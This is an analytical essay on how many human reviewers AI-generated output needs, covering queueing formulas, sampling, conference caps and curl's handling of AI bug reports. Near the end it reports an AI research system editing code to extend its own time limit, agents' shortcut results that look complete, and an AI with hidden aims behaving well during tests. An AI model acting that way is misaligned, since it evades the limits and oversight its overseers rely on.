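The same calculation applies to the organisation that produces 4,000 results a week, 200 of them wrong, and has thirty reviewers with 300 hours between them. Suppose an automated check flags 160 of the errors, and people spend 30 minutes on each flagged result. If the check also flags 2% of the 3,800 sound results, reviewers have 236 results to examine, which takes 118 hours. If it flags 10%, they have 540, which takes 270 hours, and above about 12% the work exceeds the 300 hours they have.

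Even with a 10% false-alarm rate, the machine would help a lot. If reviewers recognise 95% of the real errors among the flagged results, they catch 152, compared with about 72 when they spent 4.5 minutes on every result without the machine. But 40 errors would remain among the 3,460 results that the machine passed, and reviewers would have only 30 hours left to look for them.

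## How many reviewers does a given volume of results need?

The number of reviewers needed depends on how many results arrive, what share of them people should review, and how long a proper review takes. An organisation that hires just enough people for the average workload will still build up long queues, because results don't arrive at a steady rate. It needs some spare capacity, though proportionally less as it grows. If the volume of results keeps growing much faster than the staff, any spare capacity soon runs out.

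### The capacity condition

Naito proposes a simple test. People can review everything properly only if the volume multiplied by the time each item needs is no more than the reviewers' available time. With coverage included, the condition is

N × coverage × time per review ≤ C

To estimate how many reviewers it needs, an organisation first counts its results by type, because a new training method takes much longer to review than a spelling correction. It then measures how long a proper review of each type takes, decides what share of each type people should review, and compares the total hours required with the hours its reviewers have. In the running example, reviewing 4,000 results a week at 30 minutes each takes 2,000 hours, which requires 200 reviewers with 10 hours a week each.

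Suppose those 4,000 results are of three types:

| Type of result | Results per week | Time per review | Hours to review all | Chosen coverage | Hours needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 3,000 | 10 minutes | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Ordinary | 800 | 1 hour | 800 | 50% | 400 |
| Major | 200 | 3.5 hours | 700 | 100% | 700 |
| Total | 4,000 | 30 minutes on average | 2,000 | 22.5% | 1,150 |

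Skipping more than three quarters of the results saves only 42% of the hours, because most of the skipped ones are quick to review. The organisation would still need 115 reviewers. Planners should use the mean review time rather than the median. The median here is 10 minutes, which would give 667 hours for full coverage, a third of the true figure.

Existing records are a poor guide to how long a proper review takes. If thirty reviewers have 300 hours in total for 4,000 results, they can spend 4.5 minutes on each, and their logs will show 4.5 minutes whether or not that was enough. A better method is to give experienced reviewers a sample with known errors and no time limit, and measure how long they take to find an acceptable share of the errors. The measurement should include the work that follows a judgment, such as writing a reasoned rejection. Naito distinguishes between working out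 what kind of claim an item makes, judging it, and responding to it.

Time spent repairing missed errors also counts if the reviewers do the repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, count the human work on an AI-written draft as the review time plus any later work on errors that the review missed. If, as assumed earlier, 5% of results are wrong and reviewers find 63% of errors in 10 minutes, 30-minute reviews of 4,000 results miss 10 errors and 4.5-minute reviews miss 128. The shorter reviews save 1,700 hours, but they take more time overall if the reviewers later have to spend more than about 14 hours on each missed error.

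The share of results that people need to review is also hard to guess from an AI system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For 4,000 results a week at 30 minutes each, the difference is 192 hours of review, or about 19 reviewers.

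### Why matching the average is not enough

The organisation's original twenty reviewers had 200 hours a week to review 400 results at 30 minutes each, which is exactly enough on average. But suppose 380 results arrive one week and 420 the next. The reviewers have 10 idle hours in the first week and fall 10 hours behind in the second. They can't save the idle hours for later, so the backlog tends to grow.

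Little's law connects the size of a backlog with the time results spend in it:

average number of unfinished results = arrival rate × average time to finish one

By Little's law, if 400 results arrive each week and 1,200 are usually waiting or under review, the average result takes three weeks. In MathWorld's example, a college that admits 6,000 students a year, who stay for two years on average, has about 12,000 students. The law requires almost no assumptions about how items arrive or how long each takes. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, apply it to a supermarket that shuts overnight. According to *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, the law is exact for that day because the shop is empty at the start and end.

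A manager can therefore estimate the average delay by dividing the backlog by the number of results that arrive each week, but only if the backlog is fairly stable. If 4,000 results arrive each week and thirty reviewers clear 600 of them, the backlog will reach 34,000 after ten weeks. The estimate would then be 8.5 weeks, but at 600 a week the reviewers will take about 57 weeks to reach a result that joins the back of the queue.

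How long the delay is depends mostly on *utilisation*, the fraction of review capacity in use. For one reviewer who takes results in order of arrival, Bartolucci and Vivo give the average wait before a review starts as

wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × s

Here u is utilisation, s is the average review time, and v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The formula assumes that results arrive independently at random. In the simplest textbook case, v is 1, and the total time including the review itself is s / (1 − u):

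| Utilisation | Total time, as a multiple of review time | Total time for 30-minute reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 1 working hour |
| 80% | 5 | 2.5 working hours |
| 90% | 10 | 5 working hours |
| 95% | 20 | 10 working hours |
| 99% | 100 | 50 working hours |

Reviewers who are busy 95% of the time instead of 90% review about 6% more results, but each result takes twice as long to come back. If they are busy 100% of the time, the queue grows without limit.

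Uneven review times make the wait longer. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, v would be 0 and the wait would be half as long as in the textbook case. In the mix of minor, ordinary and major results above, v is about 2.3. At 90% utilisation, the average result in that mix would wait 7.5 hours for a reviewer, compared with 4.5 hours in the textbook case, because minor results get stuck behind major ones.

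AI assistance can therefore lengthen a queue even when it reduces the average time people spend on each task. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. Suppose a task takes a person exactly an hour by hand, and enough tasks arrive to keep that person busy 80% of the time. The average wait is two hours. With AI, the person spends 15 minutes checking each draft, but one draft in twenty later needs 10 hours of repairs. The person now spends an average of 45 minutes per task and is busy 60% of the time, yet the average wait rises to more than five hours. This example treats the repair as part of the original task. A team that set long repairs aside, or gave them to someone else, could avoid much of the delay.

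### How much spare capacity is enough?

A group of reviewers who share one queue can work much closer to full capacity than a single reviewer, because when one is stuck on a difficult result, another can take the next. Random fluctuations in the workload also shrink relative to the total as volume grows.

Planners of call centres use a simple rule for this, called square-root staffing:

c = a + b√a

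The incoming work, a, is the number of full-time reviewers it would keep constantly busy, and c is the number the organisation should have. The square root appears because, when results arrive independently, the number of reviewers needed at any moment varies with a standard deviation of roughly √a. The organisation chooses b according to how costly delays are compared with salaries. According to lecture notes from the Technion in Israel, the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang introduced the rule in 1913, and Halfin and Whitt worked out its mathematics in 1981.

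With b = 1, incoming work of 9 requires 12 reviewers, and ten times as much work requires about 100 rather than 120. Economies of scale reduce the safety margin from 33% of the incoming work to about 11%, but the reviewing itself still requires 90 reviewers.

For incoming work of 90, the choice of b has these effects:

| b | Reviewers | Utilisation | Share of results that have to wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
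| 0.5 | 95 | 95% | about 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 90% | about 22% |
| 2 | 109 | 83% | about 3% |

The shares of results that wait come from the mathematical limit for very large systems. With 12 reviewers and enough incoming work to keep 9 busy, the share is closer to 27%. *Refining Square-Root Safety Staffing by Expanding Erlang C* gives theoretical support for using the rule in moderate-sized systems too. Most waits are short. If reviews take 30 minutes, results that have to wait are delayed about 10 minutes on average with 12 reviewers and about 3 minutes with 100.

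van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, compare this with two other ways of growing. A manager who remembers that three spare reviewers were enough for a load of 9 might plan on 93 for a load of 90, and about two thirds of results would then have to wait. A manager who keeps the margin at a third would hire 120, and almost nothing would wait, but 30 reviewers would be idle on average.

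In the running example, if full-time means 40 hours a week, 2,000 hours of work is a load of 50. Adding √50 gives about 57 full-time reviewers, or nearly 230 people with 10 hours each, compared with the 200 needed to match the load exactly. The original 400 results were a load of 5, which needed about 29 people instead of 20. Ten times as many results therefore need about eight times as many reviewers.

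These savings depend on reviewers being interchangeable. If ten specialist teams each have a load of 9 and can't take each other's work, each team needs 12 reviewers, or 120 in total. A company might have 100 reviewers and still have a long queue for the two people who understand its encryption code. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore define capacity as the time of the scarcest group of reviewers, not the total headcount.

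The rule also assumes that results arrive one at a time, but AI agents may finish a run and submit many together. If results come in batches of ten, the standard deviation of the workload is roughly 2.3 times as large, so a load of 90 would need about 112 reviewers for similar protection.

Forecasting errors are an even bigger problem, because they don't shrink as an organisation grows. If work expected to occupy 90 of 100 reviewers turns out to occupy 99, most results will wait. Some surges are far larger. Naito reports that patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month, and that the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting. A patent office couldn't reasonably keep enough idle examiners for that, so it would have to bring in temporary help, limit submissions, or accept a long queue.

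### What happens as volume grows?

Suppose the organisation starts with 400 results a week and twenty reviewers. The number of results doubles every year, while the number of reviewers grows by 20%. If people review every result, the time for each falls by 40% a year:

| Year | Results per week | Reviewer hours per week | Minutes per result | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
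| 0 | 400 | 200 | 30 | 20 |
| 1 | 800 | 240 | 18 | 40 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 288 | 10.8 | 80 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 346 | 6.5 | 160 |

The last column includes no safety margin. By the third year, the organisation could keep its 30-minute reviews only if it reviewed about 22% of results. If results also became more complex, so that a proper review took 10% longer each year, each result would by then need 40 minutes of review, and reviewers would have 6.5 minutes for it.

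Starting with spare reviewers doesn't help for long. If both the load and capacity grow by a constant percentage, Naito shows that a proper review of everything remains possible for

ln(S) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)] years

where S is initial capacity divided by initial load, g is the yearly growth of the load and h is the yearly growth of capacity. An organisation that started with twice as many reviewers as it needed would run out of capacity after about 16 months in the example above. If the load grew by 30% a year instead of doubling, the same head start would last almost nine years.

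A one-time reduction in the load has the same limitation as a one-time round of hiring. Naito calculates that even a tool that permanently removed 95% of the work would delay the shortage by only 11.4 years at 30% annual growth. That may be long enough for a company that expects its tools and volume to change completely within three years. The prospect is more worrying when the load doubles every year, since with fixed capacity the same tool would delay the shortage by only a little over four years.

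Growth rates this different can't continue indefinitely, and review capacity can sometimes keep pace. Machine-learning conferences have kept up by recruiting authors as referees. But at the company that set out to double its output, the number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* recommends planning review capacity as carefully as coding capacity. It suggests setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside the output target, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without a person's approval.

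### Do people review at a constant speed?

The calculations so far use the same review time however long the queue is. In practice people speed up when they are busy, which makes a shortage look smaller than it is.

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, measured this at a large American teaching hospital. They first examined about 17,000 trips by transporters, the staff who move patients around the building. When the load was 20% higher, trips took about 3% less time. Transporters can't skip part of a trip, so they probably did move faster. But after four hours in which the share of transporters who were busy was 10 percentage points above the usual level for the shift, trips took about 0.9% longer.

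A reviewer whose workload doubles has to halve the time per item to keep up. If the transporters' pattern held for a doubling, which is well outside the data, their trips would take only about 11% less time. Reviewers who keep up with a doubled load are therefore probably skipping some of the work rather than doing all of it faster. How many more errors they miss as a result depends on how hard the errors are to find.

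The other part of the study covered 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients. When the unit was 10% fuller, patients' stays were about 20% shorter, a reduction of more than two days, although the reduction was nearer 6% in another version of the analysis. After a week in which the unit was one percentage point busier than expected, stays were about 2% longer. Kc and Terwiesch suggest that tired staff may take longer to decide when a patient can leave, or make mistakes that lead to complications.

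Patients also died more often when they entered an overworked unit. Kc and Terwiesch say a 10% increase in overwork raises mortality by 2.2%, but their calculation implies 2.2 percentage points, on an average death rate of 6.8%. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 4 points. A full unit had no clear effect on deaths in hospital unless the pressure had lasted for some time. Patients discharged earlier died slightly more often in the following month, with fewer than one extra death per thousand patients for each day earlier.

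These are observational results from one hospital, and a patient's length of stay depends on free beds as well as on how fast staff work. Patients who arrived during busy periods may also have been sicker in ways the researchers could not measure. But a later study of hospitals, *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, also finds that above a certain occupancy, staff could no longer compensate by working harder, and patients' stays got longer again. It estimates that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months. For code or research, the equivalent would be to train some engineers or scientists as reviewers and call on them only when the queue is long.

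More reviewers won't necessarily mean shorter queues either, since they may use the extra time to review more carefully. Anand, Pac and Veeraraghavan (2011), in *Quality–Speed Conundrum*, model services in which customers get more value when the provider spends longer with them, but also wait longer. In their model, adding competing providers makes each one slower and more expensive. Reviewers inside a company don't compete for customers on price, so that result may not apply to them. They still face the trade-off between quality and speed, so a company that hires reviewers should decide how much of their time should go to shortening the queue and how much to longer reviews.

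Reviewers with a long queue may be acting sensibly when they check less, because each extra minute on one result delays all the results behind it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the best response to congestion is to let more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unchecked, and to spend less time on the risky ones too. This keeps the queue stable but lets through more errors, some of which come back later as repairs. A manager who watches only the queue would not notice the extra errors.

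### Warning signs

No single measure can show whether reviewers have enough time, because people can improve almost any of them by doing something else worse.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting time, including the age of the oldest item | Delays rise from month to month | Falls when reviewers skip or rush results |
| Coverage by type of result | A smaller share gets a human review | Counts a careless click as a review |
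| Silent approvals per reviewer | They rise while written comments don't | A careful reviewer may have nothing to add |
| Errors found when someone reviews a sample again | The error rate among approved results rises | The second reviewer misses errors too |

At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, silent approvals rose from about 56% to 69% of the pull requests that people reviewed, but stayed at about half of all pull requests. Whether silent approval became more common therefore depends on which pull requests the measure includes.

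Reviewing a sample again is the most informative of these checks, because it measures errors directly. In the example with 5% faulty results, 1 in 380 accepted results was wrong when reviewers had 30 minutes per result, and 1 in 31 when they had 4.5. Suppose a second reviewer who finds nearly every error checks 100 accepted results chosen at random. The sample would contain at least one error about 23% of the time at the lower error rate and about 96% of the time at the higher one. The check takes 50 hours if each review lasts 30 minutes, so an organisation with 300 reviewer hours a week might do it once a month. The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first one decided.

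*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends planting known errors in the review queue and recording how many of them reviewers catch. This gives a quick estimate of the detection rate, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The paper's other suggested measures are approvals per hour, how long reviewers keep each item open, and how often they overrule an AI agent. If they overrule agents less often, the agents may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

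Under the same framework, organisations should set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk before a shortage occurs. If the load exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause its low-priority agents or get more reviewers. Reviewers would then not have to choose between holding up their colleagues and approving work they haven't read.

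## Which results should people review when they cannot review all?

Reviewers who can't read everything should spend their time where it prevents the most expected harm, which often means reading some results properly and leaving others unread. They also need to check a few results at random to find out whether the ones they skip are getting worse. If too many errors still get through, they can review the process that produces the results, or accept fewer results. Limits on submissions have given some reviewers relief, but the caps that conferences have adopted remove little work and often shift the burden to newcomers.

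### The value of the next minute

The expected harm that a review prevents is

p × L × d(t)

where p is the probability that the result contains an error, L is the harm if the error escapes, and d(t) is the share of such errors that a reviewer finds in t minutes. The next minute should go to the result where it raises this product most. On the earlier detection curve, with a time scale of 10 minutes, the first minute finds about 9.5% of errors, and each later minute finds 9.5% of those that remain.

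Suppose a change to a billing system has a 2% chance of containing an error that would take 500 hours to fix, and a change to a help page has a 10% chance of containing one that would take 2 hours. The expected harm is 10 hours for the billing change and 12 minutes for the help page, so the first minute of review saves about 57 minutes on the billing change and about 1 minute on the help page. Although the help page is five times as likely to contain an error, a reviewer should spend 39 minutes on the billing change before opening the help page.

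Reading the report on a risky result can take more time than it saves. Suppose an analysis has a 20% chance of using faulty data, which would waste 100 hours of later work. If the evidence of a fault is in the raw data, half an hour with the written report might reveal it only 1% of the time, which saves 12 minutes on average. Rerunning the analysis on fresh data might take two hours and reveal the fault 90% of the time, which would save 18 hours on average.

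### When an even spread catches nothing

Assigning review time one minute at a time works only if each minute spent on a result adds less than the one before. This isn't true when reviewers need time to understand a result before they can find errors in it. Suppose each of the organisation's 4,000 weekly results, 200 of them wrong, takes five minutes to understand. The thirty reviewers have 18,000 minutes a week, or 4.5 per result. If they divide their time evenly, they stop before they understand any result and catch none of the 200 wrong ones.

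They do better by choosing fewer results, even at random:

| Minutes per reviewed result | Results reviewed | Errors among them | Share found | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 | 4,000 | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| 7 | 2,571 | 129 | 18% | 23 |
| 10 | 1,800 | 90 | 39% | 35 |
| 13.6 | 1,324 | 66 | 58% | 38 |
| 20 | 900 | 45 | 78% | 35 |
| 30 | 600 | 30 | 92% | 28 |

The best choice is to spend about 13.6 minutes on each of about 1,320 results, but anything from 10 to 20 minutes per result is nearly as good. Choosing the right results matters more. If a risk score picked out 1,320 results that contained half the errors instead of a third, the same reviews would catch about 58 errors.

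Reviewers can also cut the set-up time. If the results came in groups of ten with a shared background, and one reviewer took each group, that person would need the five minutes of set-up only once per group. Spreading review time evenly over all 4,000 results would then give each one four minutes of checking and catch about 66 errors. An organisation should therefore try to group related work before it decides to skip any. But a reviewer who misunderstands the background may misjudge all ten results.

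### Where risk estimates come from

Estimates of risk often come from whoever produced the result, and they can be badly wrong. curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In November 2026 its maintainers received 45 reported vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that looks for security holes in open-source code. The service rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. Stenberg, curl's founder, reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the maintainers confirmed only five, all low-severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

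The scanner therefore usually found a real problem in the code but mislabeled it as a security problem. Part of the disagreement arose because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Still, a team that sorted its work by the scanner's labels would have treated 41 of the 45 reports as more serious than they were.

Reviewers can also look for signs that someone has taken care. *Who Pays the Review Cost* surveyed 239 practitioners, who were more willing to review an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, and evidence beyond the automatic tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code.

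These signs mostly show how easy a change is to review, and a correct change can be hard to review. Putting off the hard ones makes sense in an open-source project, where unread code usually doesn't get merged, but it would be dangerous in a company that merges changes nobody has had time to read.

### What a random sample can show

Software can rank results by risk, as it does with mammograms, but someone has to find out how often the ranking is wrong. In breast screening, cancers that appear later show which cases the software missed. Most other fields need to check a random sample of results, which gives an estimate of the error rate but catches few of the errors.

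If 1% of results are wrong, the chance that 300 random results contain no error is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Reviewers who check 300 random results and find no error can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. They need about the same number whether the organisation produces 10,000 results or 10 million.

This assumes that reviewers spot every error in the sample. If they find only 58%, as in the 13.6-minute reviews above, they need to review about 520 results. Careful reviews of 300 results, at 30 minutes each, take 150 hours, half the time the thirty reviewers have in a week.

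If one result among 10,000 would do serious harm, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Reviewers would have to check 9,500 results to have a 95% chance of finding it. When a single missed error could be a disaster, such as a change that exposes customers' data, a low average error rate gives little assurance that the results are safe.

Manufacturers faced a similar problem with mass-produced parts. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories. An inspector checks a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample has no more than a set number of defects. Otherwise, the inspector checks the whole batch.

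Suppose the organisation divides its 4,000 results into 20 batches of 200. Reviewers check 20 results from each batch and accept the batch only if they find no errors. If they catch every error in their samples, a batch with a 1% error rate passes about 81% of the time, one with a 5% error rate about 34%, and one with a 20% error rate about 1%. Checking the samples takes 200 hours. If every batch had a 5% error rate, about 13 would fail, and reviewing the remaining results in those batches would take nearly 1,200 more hours, so the organisation would have to send failed batches back to whoever made them. That would at least give the makers a reason to check their own work first.

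Acceptance sampling is useful only if some batches are worse than others. If every result has the same independent 5% chance of being wrong, reviewers learn nothing about the rest of a batch from the errors in a sample, and the extra reviews go to batches that failed by chance. AI-run research may suit the method better, because one faulty tool or dataset can spoil many results at once.

Reviewers who select results by risk still need a random sample of the rest. Suppose they read only the 1,000 results with the highest risk scores, which contain 150 of the 200 errors. If a new version of the AI agents tripled the errors among the other 3,000, from 50 to 150, the reviewers' records would not show it. Checking 100 of the 3,000 at random each week would turn up about two errors a week before the change and five after it. The increase would be fairly clear after a month, though a single week's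 figures could mislead.

To estimate the overall error rate, each low-risk result in that sample has to count for the 30 it represents. With 150 errors in the high-risk group and 2 in the sample, the estimate is 150 + 2 × 30 = 210 errors among 4,000 results, or about 5%. Dividing the 152 errors found by the 1,100 results reviewed would give 14%. Anthropic weights its sample of automatically approved code towards riskier changes, so an overall error rate estimated from that sample would need the same correction.

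### Reviewing the process instead of the output

In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a physicist could check its equations or look into how its authors work. Most real evaluation mixes the two. Carlsmith argues that the process matters more as outputs become harder to judge.

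Reviewing the process that produces results can take much less time than reviewing each result. Suppose the 4,000 results come from 50 fixed programs that each analyse 80 datasets. With 300 hours, reviewers can spend six hours on each program. If faults in the programs cause 120 of the 200 errors, and the reviewers find and fix three quarters of those faults, they prevent about 90 errors. Reviewing outputs caught at most 38 when each result needed its own set-up time. But a program review would not prevent the other 80 errors, which might come from mislabelled data or failed runs.

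Reviewing one process can substitute for reviewing many outputs only if that process produced them all. Unlike a fixed program, an agent may take different steps on each run, even with the same instructions. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine tasks. Some results looked complete but came from a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. They argue that what an agent happened to do is not automatically a method, meaning an agreed way of working that others can reproduce and challenge.

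Approving an agent's plan in advance isn't enough either, because the agent may depart from it. Passi and Singh give an example from Sakana AI's tests of its AI Scientist, a system that automates research. When experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who had read only the plan would have missed this, and so might someone who read only the final paper.

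Evidence about a process also has to carry over from work that people can check to work that they can't. An agent that converts units correctly 999 times out of 1,000 will probably get the next conversion right, but that record is almost no evidence about whether it can choose a suitable control group. Carlsmith adds that an AI system with hidden aims could distort the evidence by behaving well during tests. A process review is therefore strongest for a fixed procedure on familiar tasks. Reviewers should repeat the review when the model or tools change, and keep checking a random sample of outputs in between.

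### Caps at conferences

If reviewers still can't keep up, they can try to reduce the number of papers that reach them. Machine-learning conferences have mostly done this by limiting how many papers each author can submit. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allowed up to 25 per author in 2026, according to *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026). A cap this high affects few people, and teams can easily get round it. At ICLR 2025, the most prolific author was on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author of more than seven. *Position* (2026), which reports these figures, suggests that teams would probably respond to a cap by dropping a name from the paper rather than withholding it.

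*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) simulated a much stricter limit, under which lead authors submit only the two papers they rate highest. Submissions fell by 24%, and reviewing time per paper written fell from 6 hours to 4.5. Of the best 3% of papers, 6% never reached a reviewer, and the conference accepted 89% of that top group instead of 91%. This loss is small for the time saved, but if submissions grew as fast as they did at NeurIPS from 2024 to 2025, they would return to their old level in under a year.

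A tight submission cap works partly because authors know which of their papers are good, and authors then do some of the triage themselves. At ICML, another machine-learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did, according to *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026). A submission fee could have a similar effect, but it falls hardest on authors without funding. *California Management Review* introduced a fee in September 2026 after finding its caps insufficient.

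For ICLR 2027, authors may submit at most one paper with no author qualified to review for the conference, because such papers account for much of the recent growth in submissions across the field. The simulation found that this rule would save little work, though it makes sense as a way to keep submissions from outgrowing the pool of reviewers. The rule also mainly burdens newcomers, whereas the two-paper limit mostly blocks papers by prolific authors.

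Banning AI-written work is harder because someone has to detect it. NeurIPS required papers in its 2026 position paper track to be human-written, but a detector found substantive AI use throughout 273 of the 969 submissions (28%).

### Restrictions in open-source projects

Few popular open-source projects ban AI contributions outright. *Who Pays the Review Cost* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, and 78% of those policies allowed AI-assisted contributions. Some projects instead restrict who may contribute. For example, Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust, according to *The Final Bottleneck*.

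Restrictions based on trust save time because maintainers can apply them without reading the code, but for the same reason they exclude unknown contributors whose code is good. Afroz and colleagues, whom *Who Pays the Review Cost* also cites, estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. This may be because maintainers became warier of strangers or because strangers sent worse code. If wariness is the cause, projects may later have fewer maintainers, since some of the one-time contributors they rejected would have become maintainers.

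curl has tried more kinds of limit than most projects. Until the end of January 2026 it ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real security holes. The bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. But the share of reports that proved real fell from over 15% in earlier years to under 5% in 2025, as people sent in reports that AI had made up. According to LWN, Stenberg first asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but they soon stopped admitting to it. He also tried banning them, but they could open new accounts.

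Reports fell sharply after the bounty closed, but only briefly. By May more than one a day was arriving, twice the 2025 rate (*The pressure*, 2026). In one week in October, about ten arrived each day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026). The invented reports, however, had almost disappeared by spring, Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026). Losing the reward may have put off people who sent in nonsense, but AI models were also improving, so it is hard to say how much the closure achieved.

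Better reports also take longer to handle. A maintainer can't dismiss an accurate report at a glance, and assessing one takes hours to days, according to Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The slides quote an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000. People will keep running scans this cheap even without a reward.

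In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) recounts that the maintainers caught up on neglected work and took time off, and that no emergency arose. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause, but thought it unlikely. A permanent refusal would be much riskier, because someone has to read a report to know that it is one of the rare serious ones. In October, Stenberg reports, the project brought forward a release to fix a high-severity vulnerability, a level it had assigned only twice since 2021.

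Since October 26, curl has divided vulnerability reports by severity. Its small security team handles high and critical reports in private, and the rest go on a public page where anyone can help. The team can usually judge a report's severity quickly, and over 90% of reports in recent years were rated below high, according to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). The project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

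Reporting curl's minor vulnerabilities publicly is close to the allocation rule, because the scarcest reviewers can concentrate on the vulnerabilities that could do the most harm. Each report still takes as much work as before, but more people can share it. Public reports also give attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor vulnerabilities before a fix is out, so relieving curl's maintainers puts its users at slightly more risk.
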